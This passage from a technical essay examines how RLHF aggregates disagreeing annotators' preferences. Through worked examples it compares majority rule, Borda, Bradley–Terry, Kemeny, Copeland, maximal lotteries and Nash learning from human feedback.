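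Zhang and colleagues came close to measuring this. They ran two reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, on pairs where annotators largely agreed. But they measured how strongly each model favored whichever response it scored higher, so a model that confidently preferred the wrong response would look the same as one that equally confidently preferred the right one.

Suitable data are also scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few data sets contain several people's judgments of the same pair and keep each person's label. In PRISM, for instance, only one participant rated each conversation. MultiPref is an exception, with labels from two crowdworkers and two experts on each pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the crowdworkers' verdict conflicted with the experts' on 9.2% of those pairs.

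Unanimity among a few annotators is weak evidence of unanimity in a population. If people split evenly on a pair, five randomly chosen annotators will all agree one time in 16. Some of the reversals in the Habermas Machine data may involve pairs on which a larger group would have disagreed.

A developer could still test a reward model on the roughly 2,600 MultiPref pairs where all four annotators gave the same verdict. After excluding any ties, the developer would score both responses in each pair and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response everyone rejected. CoVal has more annotators per prompt, so it would allow a stricter version of the test. The developer should count training pairs and new pairs separately, because a flexible model can fit the training pairs and still fail on new ones.

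## Majority rule, broad acceptability and the choice of axioms

Three of the five annotators in the running profile rank A first, yet Borda, Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce all put B first. Supporters of majority rule think this is a mistake. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when a majority prefers one answer to every other, a language model should give that answer. One argument for this view is stability, since a majority would vote to replace B with A, but no majority would vote to replace A with anything else.

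The usual reply is that B is acceptable to more people, since two annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over deep support. Broad acceptability matters most when the same people keep losing. If the same three annotators want a firm stance on every political prompt, majority rule gives the other two their last choice every time.

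Critics respond that broad acceptability can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Suppose B is an inoffensive summary and C is garbled text. The five rankings could be the same, and B would win because two annotators prefer even garbled text to a one-sided argument. Second place out of three means only that an annotator likes one response more and another less, so the rankings can't show whether B is a good compromise or barely tolerable. A developer who wants broadly acceptable answers would learn more by asking annotators which responses they would accept.

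The right rule may also depend on the decision. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites the political theorist David Miller's view that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule. The paper also distinguishes preferences that a developer can personalize from judgments that must apply to everyone. Users who want different styles of answer about basic income can each have their own, but a policy on which requests the model refuses has to be the same for everyone, which makes the choice of rule harder to avoid.

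### Labeling each pair by majority vote

The simplest way to follow majorities is to replace the annotators' votes on each pair with a single label for the winner, then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects do this and treat the minority votes as noise. In the running profile, the labels are A over B, A over C and B over C. The fitted model ranks them by the Copeland rule, so A comes first with two majority wins, B second with one and C last with none.

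*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that with complete rankings and an unconstrained score for each response, this method always ranks a Condorcet winner first and never reverses a unanimous preference. The proof is the Borda argument with every pairwise share rounded to 0 or 1.

Rounding discards the size of each majority. A never loses in the rounded data, so its best-fitting score is infinite and the developer has to regularize. Adding half a fictitious win to each side of every pair puts A ahead of B by 0.76 and B ahead of C by the same 0.76, although the votes were 3–2 and 5–0. The order follows the majority, but the gaps between rewards, which also affect training, no longer reflect how many people agreed. When a vote is close, a single voter can also reverse the label. If one of A's three supporters switched to B≻A≻C, B would have two wins and come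 first.

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why standard RLHF works well in practice despite violating majority axioms in theory. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so every observed share is already 0 or 1, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training coincides with the Copeland rule. A response that wins all of its labeled comparisons gets the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this happens largely by accident, because extra labels cost money.

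The theorem applies to the labels a developer collects, which can differ from the population's preferences. Suppose the developer draws one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1 = 40%, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. B is therefore more likely than A to be the Condorcet winner of the labels, although A is the Condorcet winner among the annotators. If one person instead ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the theorem shows only that the fit recovers that person's ranking. A reward model trained on many similar prompts also averages over the people who labeled them, which moves it back toward the Borda order. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that standard RLHF follows majorities.

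### When the majorities form a cycle

Majority rule needs a further step when no Condorcet winner exists. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters: four rank A≻B≻C, four A≻C≻B, nine B≻C≻A, four C≻A≻B and two C≻B≻A. A beats B by 12–11, B beats C by 13–10 and C beats A by 15–8.

Under Copeland all three responses tie with one win each, so a model trained on majority labels would give them equal rewards. Three other well-known rules each choose a different winner. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, A's 12–11 win over B, and returns B≻C≻A. Borda puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff (the single transferable vote with one winner) eliminates C and then elects A by 12–11.

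A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability instead of naming a single winner. It is defined through a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player gains the number of annotators who prefer their response minus the number who prefer the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. A player who chooses at random using the maximal lottery's probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent does.

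In this example, A's margin over B is 1, B's margin over C is 3, and C's margin over A is 7. If a, b and c are the probabilities of choosing A, B and C, the player's average result is

- 7c − b against an opponent who chooses A,
- a − 3c against an opponent who chooses B,
- 3b − 7a against an opponent who chooses C.

None of these can be negative. This is possible only if all three are zero, which requires b = 7c and a = 3c. The lottery therefore chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C, the Borda winner, gets only 9% because A and B are almost tied.

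A maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if one exists. In the running profile, A would get 100%, even if its lead over B shrank to 51–49. Xiao and colleagues object to always returning the majority's choice because it ignores the minority. For two responses that split annotators 60–40, they propose giving the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. For more complicated disagreements, their target gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places, which is the random dictatorship described earlier. In the running profile, A would get 60% and B 40%. A maximal lottery mixes responses only when majorities conflict, so it doesn't protect a permanent minority when there is a Condorcet winner.

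### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a language model to play a version of this game. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Since it judges pairs instead of scoring responses one at a time, it can represent a cycle. The target is the policy whose worst result against any other policy is as good as possible:

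π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π≻π′)],

where P(π≻π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a fixed set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, π* is a maximal lottery. With the penalty, the result also depends on the starting policy, as in RLHF.

A language model can generate too many different responses for the game to be solved exactly. Munos and colleagues instead have the current policy generate one response and an opponent generate another, and they use the preference model's prediction as the current policy's reward. In their main method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, so the developer doesn't need to store earlier versions. They prove that the method converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game when the policy can set each response's probability separately.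 Their experiments with language models used text summarization.

Munos and colleagues argue that this approach reflects diverse preferences better than a reward model. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer response 2 to response 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards slightly favor response 1, so fully optimized RLHF would always give response 1. The Nash policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the first group grew slightly larger than the other two, RLHF would switch entirely to response 2, while the Nash probabilities would change by only a few percentage points.

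The Nash policy can change just as abruptly outside a cycle. If support for A over B fell from 51% to 49% in a two-way choice, the unpenalized Nash policy would switch from always giving A to always giving B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated preferences with the same structure as the running profile. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color, using 2,048 comparisons. The copy trained with RLHF almost always named the color corresponding to B, while the copy trained by self-play, a method related to Nash learning, almost always named the color corresponding to A. When the researchers removed the third color, both copies named the majority's favorite. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, the RLHF copy settled on one color arbitrarily, while the self-play copy named each color about a third of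 the time.

The experiment confirms the theory in a case with three possible answers. The self-play copy got its preferences from a table of the simulated votes, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works when a neural network has to predict people's preferences between responses it hasn't seen.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs with a preference model and finds a lottery over the responses. The number of comparisons grows with the square of N, so 16 responses require up to 120 comparisons per prompt, whereas a reward model would require only 16 scores.

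Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's axioms, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries. Adding a response can still change the ratio of the others' probabilities. In the example with 23 voters, the lottery always chooses A over B if C is unavailable, but with C available it chooses B more than twice as often as A. The group's verdict between A and B stays the same in both cases. The method keeps Arrow's independence condition by allowing such verdicts to form a cycle.

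### Axioms that no rule can combine

No positional scoring rule always selects the Condorcet winner. Two profiles from earlier sections prove this for three responses. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s points and last place 0, with s between 0 and 1, then B outscores A in the running profile whenever s is above 1/3, although A is the Condorcet winner. Adding the six annotators from the reinforcement example makes B the Condorcet winner, but A outscores B whenever s is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, A and B tie in both profiles, so neither Condorcet winner wins outright.

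The earlier example with these eleven annotators showed that majority rule conflicts with reinforcement, the axiom about pooling groups. Kemeny's rule avoids part of the conflict because it satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. If one ranking contradicts the fewest preferences in each of two groups, it also contradicts the fewest in the combined group, because the counts add. In this example, the original five annotators produce A≻B≻C. The other six form a balanced cycle in which A≻C≻B, C≻B≻A and B≻A≻C tie for best. The two groups have no best ranking in common, so reinforcement for whole rankings doesn't restrict the combined result. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral rule that satisfies both this form of reinforcement and a Condorcet condition.

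Majority rule also conflicts with participation, the axiom that nobody gets a worse result by submitting a ranking than by staying away. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four responses and enough voters, every rule that picks a single winner and always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one violates participation in some profile. Scoring rules satisfy participation because a ranking that puts A above B never gives B more points than A. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of the axiom.

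The next table compares six methods when every annotator ranks all the responses. The last column shows whether the method is independent of clones.

| Method | Unanimity | Condorcet winner always first | Condorcet loser never first | Reinforcement | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry, free scores | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plackett–Luce, free scores | Yes | No | No | No | No |
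| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | For whole rankings | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | For whole lotteries | Yes |

Bradley–Terry has the same entries as Borda because the two methods give the same order on complete rankings. When comparisons are incomplete or unbalanced, the guarantees in those entries may not hold. None of the six methods is strategyproof.

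Plackett–Luce satisfies only unanimity. If everyone prefers B to C but the fit gives C the higher strength, swapping the two strengths makes every annotator's ranking more probable, so the original fit can't be the best one. But Plackett–Luce can put a Condorcet loser first. For example, if ten annotators rank A≻B≻C, ten rank C≻B≻A and one ranks A≻C≻B, then B loses to both A and C by 11–10. Borda puts B last, while Plackett–Luce puts it first, with a strength of 0.39 against 0.31 for A and 0.30 for C.

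Plackett–Luce also violates reinforcement. If three annotators rank A≻B≻C and two rank C≻B≻A, it ties A and B for first. It also ties them in a second group, where one annotator ranks A≻B≻C and another ranks B≻A≻C. Reinforcement therefore requires A and B to tie when the two groups are combined, but the model fitted to all seven rankings puts A ahead, with estimated strengths of 0.45 for A and 0.42 for B.

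Near-duplicates can change the Kemeny winner too. In the profile of 23 voters, suppose the developer replaces B with eight paraphrases that everyone ranks next to one another in the same order. Overriding A's win over B now means overriding eight majorities with a margin of 1 each, for a total of 8. Overriding C's win over A means overriding a margin of only 7, so Kemeny now ranks A first. Under Copeland, adding one exact copy of B breaks the three-way tie in A's favor, since A now beats two responses. The maximal lottery still gives A 3/11 and C 1/11, and B and its copies share the rest. Halpern and colleagues warn that this stability is guaranteed only for exact duplicates, and that near-duplicates, as they define them for reward models, can still affect the lottery.

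The table lists violations but not how often they occur or how much harm they do. For example, Borda can fail to choose a Condorcet winner that has a large majority, while Moulin's theorem guarantees only that a participation failure exists for some set of rankings. Adding up the entries in each row is therefore a poor way to choose a method.

### How often majorities form cycles

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some set of rewards can reproduce every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Such rewards exist for the running profile, with A above B above C, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not produce them.

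They also calculate how likely cycles are when annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. If the responses' strengths stay within fixed limits, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists among n responses falls roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and as n^(−2/3) for five. As the number of annotators grows, the rate approaches 1/n.

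These results describe large sets of responses, whereas annotators typically rank only a few. With three annotators, three responses and all rankings equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) form a cycle. The theorem also holds the number of annotators fixed. In the same model, an unlimited population's preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so they contain no cycles when the strengths differ. The cycles therefore come from having a small panel whose members choose partly at random, and are not evidence that society's preferences about AI responses are cyclic.

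Cycles are still a practical problem for developers who use majority labels from small panels. A language model can write so many answers to a prompt that it is unlikely any one of them beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest aiming for the Smith set instead, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this might be several good summaries, each of which a majority prefers to any summary outside the set. A Smith set always exists, but it may be too large to help. In the example with 23 voters, it contains all three responses.

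A developer could find out how common real cycles are by counting them in the CoVal rankings. Narrow majorities would need more annotators, because a 9–8 result could easily be due to who happened to take part.

### Choosing axioms for feedback on AI systems

Conitzer and colleagues recommend choosing axioms to suit the application. Protection against people who vote from several accounts, for instance, matters in an online poll but not in a show of hands at a faculty meeting. They consider independence of clones important for chatbots. They are less certain about anonymity, since a developer may have reason to weight experienced annotators more heavily.

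They also propose making the aggregation rule an explicit step in training. Several people would rank the responses to a prompt, a rule chosen by the developer would combine their rankings into one, and the developer would train the reward model on the result. The developer could then use Kemeny or Copeland in place of the Borda order that ordinary Bradley–Terry training approximates. The main drawback is the extra labeling, since with five people per prompt the same budget covers a fifth as many prompts as with one. The reward model may also fail to preserve the rule's guarantees on new responses.

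Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF differs from elections in ways that limit how much voting theory can settle. In a typical election, every voter can rank a short, fixed list of candidates, and the goal is to pick a winner. In RLHF, the possible responses are practically endless and each annotator sees only a few, so satisfying an axiom on the ranked responses guarantees little about the rest. They rewrite several axioms to cover unseen responses and annotators, and to ignore differences in reward smaller than a threshold ε.

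The rewriting can change what an axiom means. The rewritten Condorcet consistency requires A to score higher than B by more than ε if the annotators' average reward for A exceeds their average reward for B by more than ε. Suppose three annotators value A at one point more than B, and two value B at two points more than A. B's average is 0.2 points higher, so with ε set to zero the axiom requires B to score higher, even though A wins the vote 3–2. The new axiom is about average utility, which pairwise choices generally can't reveal.

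Dai and Fleisig also suggest that some axioms may matter less in RLHF, because requiring the majority's favorite to win has no clear meaning when the output is a score for every response. But strong optimization with a small β can make the policy give the highest-scoring response almost every time, so the developer in effect picks a winner for each prompt. They also consider strategic behavior less pressing, partly because earlier work on classifiers found that around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. On a typical CoVal prompt, however, two people make up more than 10% of the participants.

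Which axioms are useful also depends on who the voters are. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating written principles, such as those in Constitutional AI, as voters and combining their rankings with an explicit rule.

| Issue | Many anonymous annotators | A few written principles |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | More annotators reduce it | No larger population to sample |
| Unanimity | Rare in large groups | Common, so violations matter more |
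| Equal weight | The usual democratic default | May be wrong if one principle has priority |
| Misreporting | Possible, especially in public exercises | Principles can't lie, though their authors can choose them strategically |
| Duplicate voters | One person with several accounts | Two principles that express the same idea |

Giving every principle an equal vote can be hard to defend. If helpfulness, clarity and safety each have one vote, a response favored on the first two can win despite a serious safety objection. Including both "be polite" and "be respectful" would give courtesy two votes, even if the author only meant to clarify one idea. A developer can avoid these problems by weighting the principles or giving one priority over the others.

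If three annotators produce a cycle, the developer can ask more people, but that won't resolve a cycle among three principles, because the principles are the only voters. A maximal lottery would choose among the conflicting answers at random, which may be reasonable for matters of taste. When helpfulness conflicts with safety, however, the same request would sometimes get a cautious answer and sometimes a risky one, so the developer would probably do better to decide in advance which principle takes priority.
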